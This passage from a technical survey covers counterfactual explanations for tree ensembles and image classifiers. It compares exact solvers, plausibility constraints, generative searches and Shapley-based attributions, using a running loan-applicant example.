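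FOCUS found counterfactuals significantly closer to the original inputs than feature tweaking did in 20 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and distance measure, while feature tweaking's were significantly closer in 8. FOCUS also found a valid counterfactual for every input. The smoothed models agreed with the originals on only 70 to 95% of predictions, so counterfactuals must be checked against the original trees.

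The single-tree column shows that FOCUS does not always find the nearest counterfactual. On three of the four datasets, its counterfactuals were on average 11 to 19% farther away than those of feature tweaking. It is unclear how far FOCUS falls short on ensembles. Lucic and colleagues also compared it with DACE, an optimisation method by Kanamori and colleagues, and FOCUS's counterfactuals were nearer in five of six settings. DACE could not handle the other six models because of a size limit in the free version of its solver. But DACE minimises a different objective, which includes a penalty for unusual inputs, so the comparison does not show how much farther away FOCUS's counterfactuals are than the nearest possible ones.

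### OCEAN: the trees as a mixed-integer program

A *mixed-integer program* minimises an objective function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Solvers can prove that no better solution exists. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) formulates the search for the nearest counterfactual as such a program. In its method, OCEAN, one group of variables describes the counterfactual's route through each tree, and another describes its feature values, which all the trees share.

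For the route, $y_v$ is 1 if the counterfactual passes through node $v$ and 0 otherwise. A yes-or-no variable $\lambda_d$ for each level $d$ of the tree is 1 if the route turns left there and 0 if it turns right. The constraints for one tree are

$$y_{\text{root}} = 1, \qquad y_v = y_{\text{left}(v)} + y_{\text{right}(v)},$$

$$\sum_{v \text{ at level } d} y_{\text{left}(v)} \le \lambda_d, \qquad \sum_{v \text{ at level } d} y_{\text{right}(v)} \le 1 - \lambda_d.$$

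The first line sends one unit of flow from the root to the leaves. The second forces all of the flow in one direction at each level, so it reaches a single leaf. One variable per level is enough because a route visits only one node per level. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 5 therefore needs 500 binary variables for the routes, while earlier formulations needed one for every leaf and one for every feature band.

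Without further constraints, the trees could choose contradictory routes. One tree of the loan model might assume a debt ratio below 5 and another a debt ratio of at least 30. To prevent this, OCEAN sorts the thresholds of feature $i$ as $x_i^1 < \dots < x_i^{k_i}$ and adds the ends of its range as $x_i^0$ and $x_i^{k_i+1}$. A variable $\mu_i^j$ between 0 and 1 records how much of the band above threshold $j$ lies below the feature's value, so that

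$$x_i = x_i^0 + \sum_{j=0}^{k_i} \big(x_i^{j+1} - x_i^j\big)\, \mu_i^j .$$

For a debt ratio of 29 on a range from 0 to 100, the three variables are 1, 0.96 and 0, because $5 \cdot 1 + 25 \cdot 0.96 + 70 \cdot 0 = 29$. For every node $v$ that splits on threshold $j$ of the feature, the following constraints link these values to the routes:

$$\mu_i^{j-1} \ge \mu_i^j, \qquad \mu_i^j \le 1 - y_{\text{left}(v)}, \qquad \mu_i^{j-1} \ge y_{\text{right}(v)}, \qquad \mu_i^j \ge \varepsilon\, y_{\text{right}(v)} .$$

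If the route turns left at $v$, the second constraint sets $\mu_i^j$ to zero, which keeps the feature at or below the threshold. If it turns right, the last two push the feature just above it. A final constraint requires the desired class $c^*$ to beat every other class $c$:

$$\sum_t \sum_{\text{leaves } v \text{ of } t} w_t\, p_{tvc^*}\, y_{tv} > \sum_t \sum_{\text{leaves } v \text{ of } t} w_t\, p_{tvc}\, y_{tv},$$

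where $w_t$ is the weight of tree $t$ and $p_{tvc}$ is the probability of class $c$ in leaf $v$.

The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. Solving this easier problem gives a lower bound on the distance. The solver then fixes one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, computes new bounds, and drops any branch whose bound exceeds the distance of the best counterfactual so far. When no branches remain, the best counterfactual found is optimal.

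The formulation accepts further linear constraints, which, like the rules in GeCo, can fix features, restrict the direction in which they change, or link them. It also handles trees with oblique splits. To get a second counterfactual, one adds a constraint that excludes the first and solves the program again.

Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with feature tweaking and two exact methods, MACE and OAE, on random forests of 100 trees with depth 5. MACE, by Karimi and colleagues, repeatedly uses a logic solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. OAE is the earlier mixed-integer formulation by Cui and colleagues. The table shows the average time in seconds per explanation for 20 cases per dataset. For feature tweaking, it also gives the total distance, measured as the sum of absolute changes, as a multiple of the optimum.

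| Dataset (features) | Feature tweaking | MACE | OAE | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income (11) | 3.0 (15.9 times) | 20.6 | 28.4 | 1.2 |
| Credit card default (14) | 29.4 (10.2 times) | 41.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Reoffending (5) | 22.7 (4.5 times) | 15.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| German credit (9) | 16.3 (4.8 times) | 19.0 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Online news (47) | 10.1 (31.7 times) | Over 900 | Over 900 | 3.0 |
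| Phishing (30) | 11.0 (1.4 times) | Over 900 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spam (57) | None found | Over 900 | Over 900 | 2.7 |
| Student performance (30) | None found | Over 900 | 69.6 | 1.1 |

On the six datasets where feature tweaking found counterfactuals, it was slower than OCEAN, and its counterfactuals often required far larger changes than necessary. OCEAN took between 8 and 83 seconds with 500 trees, and between 5 and 73 seconds with 100 trees of depth 8. The comparison did not include FOCUS.

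### Constraint programming and satisfiability solvers

Much of the recent work replaces the mixed-integer program with a formulation closer to the logic of trees. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPCF, which uses *constraint programming*. CPCF represents each numerical feature by a single whole number, the index of its band, and chooses exactly one leaf per tree. Each leaf limits the band indices. In the loan model, choosing the third tree's 4-point leaf restricts the debt ratio to its lowest band, which rules out the leaf in the first tree that requires a debt ratio of at least 30. Such deductions remove many combinations before the solver has to try them.

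Another option is *MaxSAT*, which works only with true-or-false statements. Some must hold, such as "the input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree". Others, such as "the debt ratio stays above this threshold", carry a penalty if they fail. Each penalty equals the distance to the next threshold, so the total penalty is the counterfactual's distance from the original input. Raevskaya and Lehtonen proposed this formulation in 2025 for *hard voting*, where each tree casts one vote for a class. Khouna and colleagues extended it to *soft voting*, where the ensemble adds up numerical scores.

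They tested these methods on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features, for random forests with both kinds of voting and for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. The ensembles had 10 to 500 trees of depth 5, or 100 trees of depth 3 to 8. Each search had a 900-second limit.

- For hard voting, MaxSAT was usually the fastest.
- For soft voting and XGBoost, CPCF was the fastest overall, while MaxSAT became inefficient because it has to translate numerical scores into a large number of true-or-false statements.
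- MACE was the fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

On soft-voting forests of the standard size (100 trees of depth 5), CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across datasets, while OCEAN's ranged from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. At this size, both proved optimality for more than 99% of the inputs on all three types of ensemble.

CPCF's advantage over OCEAN comes largely from the time needed to build the optimisation model. Excluding that time, the two methods were about equally fast on ensembles of the standard size. A lender who explains thousands of decisions by the same ensemble could build the model once and reuse most of it, so OCEAN may serve that lender just as well. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the same advice on choosing a solver, but in such similar words that it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

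The voting rule also affects correctness. ocean-py's *Weighted MaxSAT Backend*, a page in the OCEAN software's documentation, describes an option that makes each tree of a random forest cast one vote. Forests in the Python library scikit-learn average probabilities instead, so with that option the solver can return a counterfactual that is optimal for a voting rule the deployed forest does not use. Rounding can cause similar errors, because optimal counterfactuals often lie just past a threshold. Khouna and colleagues tightened OCEAN's numerical tolerances for this reason. One query to the original model is enough to check whether a counterfactual changes the prediction as intended.

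### Precomputing or restricting the regions

If many people need explanations from the same ensemble, computing its regions in advance can be worthwhile. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), by Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, describes a method that stores the regions of each class in a search tree, which groups neighbouring regions together. For a new applicant, the method skips every group that cannot contain a region closer than the best one found so far. The answer is exact, like the lookup in our table of six approved regions. But the method still has to compute and store the regions, which probably limits it to ensembles with a manageable number of them.

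Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, restrict the search to regions that contain at least one real data point, so there are never more regions to check than data points, however many trees there are. The counterfactual found is valid but may not be the nearest. If no past applicant combined an income below 50 with a debt ratio below 5, the method would never suggest lowering the debt ratio to 4. Excluding that suggestion may be an advantage, since it would probably be unrealistic.

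### Is a proof of optimality worth the time?

Parmentier and Vidal argue that optimal counterfactuals should gradually become a requirement. A heuristic can recommend close to the smallest change that would work to one applicant and a far larger change than necessary to another, and neither can tell which they received. Artelt and colleagues suggest instead that it may be reasonable to settle for a counterfactual with useful properties, because finding the best one is hard, even approximately.

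The argument from hardness is weak for ensembles of the sizes tested, because it concerns the worst case and the solvers usually finish within seconds or minutes, which is fast enough for a refusal letter. The argument is stronger for larger models. Neither group of experiments used more than 500 trees, and both limited the depth to 8, while random forests often contain much deeper trees. FOCUS also remains useful for distance measures that do not fit the exact formulations, such as the angle between the original input and the counterfactual.

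Proving that a counterfactual is the closest one is only as meaningful as the distance measure used. For our applicant, the best advice changes if the scale for income falls below 8. A counterfactual 5% farther than the optimum is therefore not clearly worse, but one 16 times as far almost certainly is.

One can also stop an exact solver early. OCEAN and CPCF then return the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the optimal distance. If that counterfactual is at distance 1.10 and the bound is 1.00, it is at most 10% farther away than the nearest one. FOCUS and feature tweaking give no such bound. Khouna and colleagues found that CPCF reaches good solutions sooner than OCEAN, so it is better suited to stopping early.

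Exact solvers can also prove that no counterfactual exists, for example when our applicant's debt ratio has to stay at 40. If a heuristic search finds no counterfactual, one may still exist.

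## Keeping counterfactuals plausible

A solver can prove that no nearer counterfactual exists, but the nearest one may still be unrealistic. For the refused loan applicant (income 40, debt ratio 40, 1 year in the job), the counterfactual that changes the fewest features lowers his debt ratio to 4. It is also the nearest one if the income scale is below 8. But if only one in a thousand applicants with similar incomes has a debt ratio below 5, he would be trying to reach a ratio that almost nobody in his position has achieved.

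The model's output is also less trustworthy there. Tree 3 gives 4 points to anyone with a debt ratio below 5. If nearly all the training cases behind that rule had high incomes, the lender has little evidence about whether a low earner with the same ratio would repay. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, warn that someone who acts on such a counterfactual may get the loan and then default. Searches for the nearest counterfactual easily end up in such regions. In Parmentier and Vidal's example from the iris data, the nearest counterfactual lies in a region with few flowers, where a random forest assigns classes more or less arbitrarily.

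### Three meanings of "plausible"

Researchers use the word for at least three properties of a counterfactual:

- It is near a real case, so at least one person in the data is similar.
- It lies in a region of high density, so many people are similar.
- It is reachable, so this applicant could get there, given how the features affect one another.

A counterfactual can have one of these properties without the others. A single unusual customer with income 40 and a debt ratio of 4 is enough to satisfy the first property but not the second. A 50-year-old applicant may resemble hundreds of approved 40-year-olds, but he cannot become 40.

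A less obvious reachability problem arises when changing one feature affects another. A search that treats features as independent does not account for this. Suppose approval required 5 points, so our applicant needed an income of 50, a debt ratio of 29 and 2 years in the job. Many customers may fit that description, but if he has to change employers to earn 50, his years in the job fall to 0 and he has to wait two years to qualify.

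Most programs handle reachability with hand-written rules. GeCo and OCEAN, for example, let users write rules that link features, and OCEAN can also limit the total time a set of changes may take. Density estimates cannot replace such rules, because data on which features occur together do not show how changing one feature affects another.

### Chains of real cases

A search that returns only real cases, as the What-If Tool does, guarantees the first property. FACE (feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations), the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, also looks for a chain of real cases that leads from the applicant to the counterfactual:

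1. Query the model for every case in the data, and estimate the density $\hat p$ of the data.
2. Connect two cases if they are at most $\varepsilon$ apart and the rules permit the change from one to the other.
3. Give each connection the weight

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot d(x_i, x_j),$$

so that a step costs more if it is long or passes through a sparse region.

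4. Mark as targets all cases that reach a minimum score and a minimum density.
5. Find the cheapest path to a target with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

(The published pseudocode keeps a forbidden connection if the two cases are close together. This contradicts the text, so programmers should follow the text.)

FACE needs no gradients, and after its first step it can find a counterfactual for anyone in the data without querying the model again. The next table shows FACE applied to our applicant. The densities are invented and given as a share of the highest density in the data. With a scale of 5 for income and 20 for the debt ratio, lowering the debt ratio alone is the shorter route.

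| Step (income, debt ratio) | Distance | Density halfway | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 to 40, 28 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 40, 28 to 40, 16 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 40, 16 to 40, 4 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 3.18 |
| **Debt ratio only** | **1.80** | | **4.98** |
| 40, 40 to 45, 35 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 45, 35 to 50, 29 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 1.19 |
| **Income and debt ratio** | **2.55** | | **2.06** |

FACE recommends changing both features, although that route is longer. Dividing by the highest density is necessary because a density can exceed 1, which makes its negative logarithm less than zero, and Dijkstra's algorithm does not work with negative edge weights.

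The main practical problem is dataset size. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), the FACE implementation in CARLA, a benchmarking library, needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases. With 30,000 cases, that is 900 million entries, so the study used only a fraction of its data. FACE also returns only cases already in the data, so a different sample can lead to different advice.

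Later methods relax some of these limits. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) starts from a known counterfactual and builds a graph only between it and the applicant. It checks the density at several points along each step, since a step with a dense midpoint can still cross a low-density region. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the negative log-likelihood along the whole path.

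There is little evidence that FACE gives people better advice. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested it on a toy dataset and on handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate zeros. On the toy data, FACE found no counterfactual with strict thresholds, a good one with looser thresholds, and a bad one when the thresholds were loosened further. A chain of customers also consists of different people, so having customers who earn 40, 45 and 50 does not mean that anyone moved from 40 to 50.

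### Outlier scores and isolation forests

A simpler approach is to score how unusual each candidate is, then penalise or exclude the unusual ones. The local outlier factor, for example, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. DACE uses this score to penalise unusual inputs, and P2CE filters its candidates with an outlier detector. Any query-based search can do something similar, because the score depends on the data, not the model.

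Parmentier and Vidal chose an *isolation forest* for OCEAN. Each of its trees splits a random sample of the data at random thresholds until every case is alone in a leaf. An unusual case tends to be alone after only a few splits, so a low average depth indicates an outlier. The forest consists of trees, so OCEAN can describe it with the same variables as the model itself. If $y_{tv}$ is 1 when the counterfactual reaches leaf $v$ of tree $t$, and $d_{tv}$ is the depth of that leaf, the constraint is

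$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} d_{tv}\, y_{tv} \ge \delta\, T .$$

Parmentier and Vidal trained the isolation forest on cases from the desired class and set $\delta$ so that 10% of them counted as outliers. The table compares the optimal counterfactuals without and with the constraint.

| Dataset | Plausible without constraint | Distance, without / with | Seconds, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 55% | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 1.82 |
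| Credit card default | 0% | 0.03 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 1.54 |
| Reoffending | 25% | 0.12 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.85 |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 / 1.13 | 0.60 / 1.71 |
| Online news | 100% | 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.34 / 1.64 |
| Phishing | 35% | 0.78 / 2.40 | 0.36 / 1.81 |
| Spam | 100% | 0.02 / 0.02 | 2.71 / 4.43 |
| Student performance | 40% | 1.18 / 1.63 | 0.62 / 1.36 |

With the constraint, all counterfactuals were plausible, but only because the same forest served as both constraint and test. The unconstrained optimum's failure rate on that test is more informative. It was 100% on the credit card data, where the nearest plausible counterfactual was almost 19 times as far away as the unconstrained optimum. The constraint added a modest amount of computing time.

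### Searching a generative model

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. One common type, the variational autoencoder, compresses each input into a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the input from that code. The space of codes is called the *latent space*. Changing the code instead of the input makes the decoder adjust all the features together, so an applicant with a higher income might also get more years in their job.

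The method for searching the codes is a separate choice. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) describes several methods that pass the classifier's gradient back through the decoder, which does not work for trees. Random sampling around the applicant's code, similar to Growing Spheres, needs only queries to the classifier. CCHVAE, a model-agnostic method by Pawelczyk and colleagues, searches the latent space while holding features such as age fixed.

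Zhang and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from data step by step. Their method adds noise to the applicant's features, then removes it. At each step, the classifier's gradient moves the result towards the desired class, and a second gradient pulls it back towards the original applicant.

Categories such as housing status have no gradient. Trying every combination would require a number of classifier evaluations equal to the product of the numbers of options, or 100,000 for five features with ten options each. The method therefore replaces each category with a vector of positive numbers that add up to 1:

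$$\tilde x_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((g_j + \log \pi_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $g_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, the vector approaches a single 1 among zeros, which is an ordinary category.

Zhang and colleagues call their approach model-agnostic, but it requires a differentiable classifier. For a tree ensemble, one could guide the diffusion with a smooth surrogate and check each result against the trees. FACE, outlier scores and random latent search don't need a surrogate, and the isolation-forest constraint needs the trees' structure but no gradient.

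### Global Counterfactual Directions

For images, changing individual pixels nearly always produces something unrealistic, so a generative model is hard to avoid. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, search one with queries alone. Their diffusion autoencoder represents an image by two codes. A semantic code $z$, typically 512 numbers long, captures content such as age or a smile. A noise code as large as the image captures fine detail such as the arrangement of single hairs. The search changes only the semantic code:

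1. Take one source image $x$, add random vectors from a small ball to its semantic code, and decode each result into an image $\tilde x$.
2. For each $\tilde x$, query the classifier for its score $f(\tilde x)$ and measure how different the two images look, $s(x, \tilde x)$, with LPIPS, a measure that agrees well with human judgement.
3. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the code. Call its outputs $p_f$ and $p_s$.
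4. Compute the proxy's gradient at the source image's code,

$$d = \nabla_z \big( p_f(z) + \lambda\, p_s(z) \big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the cost of visible change. Moving against $d$ should lower the score of the current class.

5. For any other image, move its code along this line in even steps, decode and query each result, and keep the one with the lowest $f + \lambda s$.

Step 4 uses the proxy's gradient, so the classifier can stay a black box. The method is efficient because a direction found from one image works for an entire dataset, and each new image requires only the queries in step 5. Sobieski and Biecek found directions for age and smiling in two collections of celebrity portraits. The table compares them with TiME, an earlier method that only queries the classifier but also requires its training data, and with ACE, which uses the classifier's gradients. FID measures how much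 the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Task | Flipped decisions (%): GCD / TiME / ACE | FID: GCD / TiME / ACE |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, age | 96.0 / 89.9 / 95.0 | 9.5 / 20.9 / 5.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.5 / 97.1 / 95.0 | 7.3 / 11.0 / 3.2 |
| CelebA, age | 96.0 / 84.3 / 96.2 | 8.7 / 13.4 / 1.5 |
| CelebA, smile | 97.2 / 89.9 / 97.6 | 7.2 / 11.2 / 1.3 |

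(GCD stands for Global Counterfactual Directions. The ACE figures are for its version with an absolute-difference penalty.)

Without gradients, GCD flips about as many decisions as ACE, but its images are less realistic. The choice of source image hardly affects the flip rate, which averaged 96.4% for age on CelebA-HQ across five source images, with a standard deviation of 0.8. On chest X-rays, a single direction per finding flipped 75% to 91% of decisions.

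To get several counterfactuals for one image, Sobieski and Biecek also use the directions in which the proxy's loss curves most (the leading eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives). These directions are perpendicular and tend to change different things, but they are less reliable. The best three for smiling on CelebA-HQ flipped 91%, 78% and 73% of decisions.

### The attribution map and why finite differences failed

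A counterfactual image usually contains irrelevant changes too. In one example, removing a smile also altered a hair clip and the eyes. Sobieski and Biecek therefore derive an attribution map, BB-LIG (black-box latent integrated gradients), from the images along the latent path. They follow the direction until the classifier's output is about 0 and use that image as the reference $x'$. With $m$ images $x^1, \dots, x^m$ along the path, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

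$$a_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m-1} \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{f(x^{k+1}) - f(x^k)}{x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k}.$$

If a pixel does not change in a step, that step contributes zero. Computing the map takes only $m$ queries, however many pixels the image has.

When they instead used finite differences along a path to a black image, the map was meaningless, and they concluded that Integrated Gradients does not easily convert to a query-only method. The formula above explains the failure. On a straight path, a pixel changes by the same amount in every step, a share $1/(m-1)$ of its total change. That amount cancels, leaving

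$$a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

for every pixel that is not already black. The map is flat, whatever the classifier does. All the pixels change at once, and each gets credit for the whole change in output. Applied to the loan model, the formula gives 5 points each to income, the debt ratio and years in the job, although the two applicants' scores differ by only 5. Changing one pixel at a time, or all of them at random as GEEX does, avoids this error.

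BB-LIG avoids a flat map only because pixels on a latent path change at uneven rates, but this unevenness can also make attributions too large. Suppose a pixel changes by 0.2 over ten steps, an average of 0.02 per step, but by only 0.001 in a step where the output changes by 0.3. That step contributes $0.02 \cdot 0.3/0.001 = 6$, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. The map therefore depends on how evenly a pixel changes as well as on whether the classifier uses it.

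In the smile example, BB-LIG highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose and barely highlights the hair clip, which looks mostly sensible. But the quantitative test only showed that the maps were more concise than the plain difference between the two images. It did not measure whether the highlighted pixels affect the classifier.

### Distilling an image classifier

Image classifiers usually have gradients, but following them often leads to an adversarial example, an image altered in tiny, meaningless ways that change the decision. Using a generative model does not fully prevent this. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds *distillation*, which trains a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs. Training on blends of images and on adversarial examples, along with smoother activation functions,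 makes this copy smoother. The search follows the copy's gradient and stops when the original classifier changes its decision.

SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer) found a counterfactual for every image in a synthetic dataset of grey squares, but for only 2% of them when it ran without the distilled copy.

In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) combine distillation with ready-made image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, so users do not have to train one for each dataset. They compared several sources of gradients on a classifier for blond hair. The first column gives the share of all images for which the counterfactual changed the decision of a separate smoothed classifier. The second gives the share of successful counterfactuals that changed both classifiers' decisions.

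| Source of the gradient | Smoothed classifier flipped (%) | Both flipped, among successes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 28.0 | 44.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.0 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies of the image) | 56.0 | 80.0 |
| Distilled classifier | 72.0 | 86.7 |

This comparison favours distillation, because the smoothed classifier used to evaluate the results was trained much like the copy that guides the search. Retraining is a more independent test. Zeid and Bender used tissue images in which malignant samples came from one hospital and benign ones from another, so that a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital. Retraining it with their counterfactuals cut its errors by 47.9%, compared with 22.2% for SCE.

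Distillation needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it should also work when the classifier can be reached only through an interface. However, Zeid and Bender gave their copy nearly the same architecture as the original, and an outsider would not know that architecture. Neither study distilled a tree ensemble.

### What the CEL benchmark measured

In their CEL benchmark, Furman and colleagues compared the plausibility of counterfactuals from different methods for tabular data. For each dataset, they trained a density model on the cases that the classifier assigned to each class and used it to score the counterfactuals. They averaged the results over logistic regression and a neural network. The table summarises their main comparison of seven local methods.

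| Criterion | Best | Worst or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Most methods, at or near 100% | CADEX on mixed data; Artelt and Hammer's method varied most |
| Distance | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE | SACE |
| Few changed features | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | – |
| Density | PPCEF and CCHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
| Average time | CCHVAE (11.7 seconds) | CEGP (474.4 seconds) |

CADEX adapts a technique for adversarial examples, CEGP moves the input towards typical members of the desired class, and SACE reuses pairs of past cases. PPCEF uses a *normalizing flow*, a generative model that can compute the density of any input. CCHVAE is the autoencoder method described earlier.

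As one would expect, methods that model the data produce more plausible counterfactuals than methods that focus on small changes. But PPCEF's high density is weak evidence, because Furman and colleagues measure density with a normalizing flow, which PPCEF also uses. The ranking may also depend on the measure. In their results section, they praise PPCEF and CCHVAE for density, but in their conclusion they credit SACE with staying closest to the data.

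The benchmark is only a rough guide for tree ensembles. Its main comparison includes no tree ensembles, and some of its methods, including Wachter and colleagues' method, would stall on them. Trees also behave differently from logistic regression in sparse regions, where a single training case can create a jump in the prediction. Plausibility constraints could therefore matter more for trees than these results suggest.

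### When plausibility hides a model's flaws

Parmentier and Vidal argue that there is no real trade-off between distance and plausibility, because a misleading target helps no one, however near it is. The argument is convincing for advice to an applicant but not for an audit. An isolation forest would probably exclude the counterfactual with a debt ratio of 4, and the lender might then never notice that the model approves anyone with a debt ratio below 5, even someone with no income.

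Bender and colleagues similarly consider a poor-looking image counterfactual that reveals what the classifier uses more valuable than a beautiful one that does not. For example, a classifier might recognise smiles by a copyright tag that appears on most photos of smiling people. A generator that cannot draw the tag will never reveal this. Low resolution can also hide what a classifier uses. Zeid and Bender found that their classifier for blond hair also relied on blue eyes, which an older method missed because it worked with smaller images.

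Distillation can also hide flaws. Changing a few pixels may flip the original classifier's decision but not that of a smoothed copy. Bender and colleagues nevertheless count avoiding such cases as an improvement in fidelity, since local quirks do not represent how the classifier behaves in general. This is reasonable for finding out which features the classifier relies on, but not for finding out how easily it can be fooled.

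It is therefore worth running the search twice, with and without the plausibility constraint. If the two counterfactuals are about equally far from the input, plausibility requires little extra change. A large gap, like the one between 0.03 and 0.56 on the credit card data, means that the model's decision changes very close to real applicants, in a region with little training data. The applicant should get the plausible counterfactual, and the people responsible for the model should see both.

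## Attributing the change between an input and its counterfactual

The nearest counterfactual for the refused loan applicant raises his income from 40 to 50 and lowers his debt ratio from 40 to 29. It shows what to change, but not how much each change contributes to the 4-point gain. An attribution can divide the gain between the two changes, using the counterfactual as the reference input it requires.

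Mei and Lin describe how bank analysts often use a *walk* to divide such a difference. A walk is permutation sampling with a single order, so the credit depends on the order the analysts choose.

| Order of changes | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 | 3 |
| Debt ratio first | 4 | 0 |
| Average of both (Shapley values) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The analyst already has the outputs for both applicants, so computing the Shapley values for $k$ changed features takes only $2^k - 2$ more queries. That is 2 queries for this counterfactual and 30 for one with five changes. Unchanged features add no queries.

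### Telling useful changes from idle ones

Some researchers instead rank features by how often they change across a set of counterfactuals. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a flaw in this count with a model that returns 1 if condition A holds and either B holds or C and D both hold. The counterfactual switches off all four conditions and a fifth, E, so the count scores all five equally, even though the model ignores E.

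Counting changes gives each condition 1/5. The Shapley values of the decision are 7/12 for A, 3/12 for B, 1/12 each for C and D, and 0 for E. A gets the most because switching it off is enough to change the decision. (The paper calls this change necessary, but undoing it leaves the decision changed, because the other changes also suffice.)

The two measures agree if the counterfactual makes as few changes as possible and the count gives each changed feature an equal share. No smaller set of those changes flips the decision, so it always flips when the last feature is switched, and each feature is last equally often. Shapley values of the decision therefore add no information to the list of changes in a maximally sparse counterfactual, and learning more requires explaining the score instead.

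### Counterfactual SHAP

A single counterfactual shows only one way to change the decision. Counterfactual SHAP, proposed by Albini and colleagues in 2022, uses a set of counterfactuals as the reference sample and computes ordinary Shapley values with marginal draws from this set. It also reports a direction for each feature, which is up if the feature's average in the set is above the applicant's value and down if it is below.

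For our applicant, we can average the attributions from the two counterfactuals found earlier: income 50 with a debt ratio of 29, and income 40 with a debt ratio of 4. In the first, income accounts for 2.5 points and the debt ratio for 1.5. In the second, the debt ratio accounts for all 4. On average, raising income accounts for 1.25 points and lowering the debt ratio for 2.75. These directions are right, but the average of the two counterfactuals (income 45, debt ratio 16.5) is still refused, so the attribution summarizes the options but does not replace them.

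Albini and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees for home equity credit, LendingClub loans and wine quality. As counterfactuals, they used the nearest training cases with the other prediction. They measured an attribution's usefulness by simulating a person who changes only the few features with the largest adverse attributions, in the suggested directions, until the decision changes. They measured the size of the change as the total shift in the features' percentile ranks.

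The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with Shapley values whose references come from all cases with the other prediction. It shows the percentage of people for whom Counterfactual SHAP led to a lower cost, minus the percentage for whom it led to a higher one. Each cell gives the results for people who may change one, three or five features.

| Counterfactuals used | Home equity credit | LendingClub | Wine quality |
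|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 / −18.1 / −31.7 | −28.0 / −5.0 / 8.0 | −0.4 / 8.2 / 8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 / 7.0 / 5.3 | −14.0 / 6.7 / 21.6 | 9.6 / 17.8 / 19.1 |
| 100 | −1.0 / 6.3 / 6.4 | −7.8 / 5.0 / 17.1 | 7.9 / 15.2 / 9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 / 1.6 / 3.7 | −1.2 / 1.8 / 7.7 | 0.7 / −26.6 / −37.0 |

Using 10 to 100 counterfactuals worked best. A single counterfactual often did worse than the general references. So did 1,000 on the wine data, presumably because many of them were no longer close to the explained case. Even with 10 or 100, the method was slightly to clearly worse on both credit datasets when only one feature could change.

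The comparison also favours Counterfactual SHAP because it had directions tailored to each person, while the competing method used the same direction for everyone, based on each feature's correlation with the label. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the directions rather than the attributions. The extra computation is negligible. Counterfactual SHAP took 0.65 milliseconds per explanation with 100 neighbours on the home equity data, compared with 0.60 for the competing method with 100 references.

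### Path credit near a boundary

The crossing sum, which credits each jump along the straight path to the feature that crosses a threshold, gives a different answer for our applicant. His debt ratio falls below 30 at $t = 10/11$, but his income is still 49.1, so the score stays at 0. The score jumps to 4 only at the end of the path, when his income reaches 50, so income gets all 4 points and the debt ratio gets none.

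This result depends on exactly where the path ends. All the end points in the next table have a debt ratio of 29 and a score of 4.

| Income at the end point | Crosses last | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Income | 4 | 0 |
| 51 | Both at once | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 52 | Debt ratio | 1 | 3 |
| 60 | Debt ratio | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5 in every row. Path credit changes because a feature that starts at distance $g$ from its threshold and ends at distance $h$ beyond it crosses at

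$$t = \frac{g}{g + h}.$$

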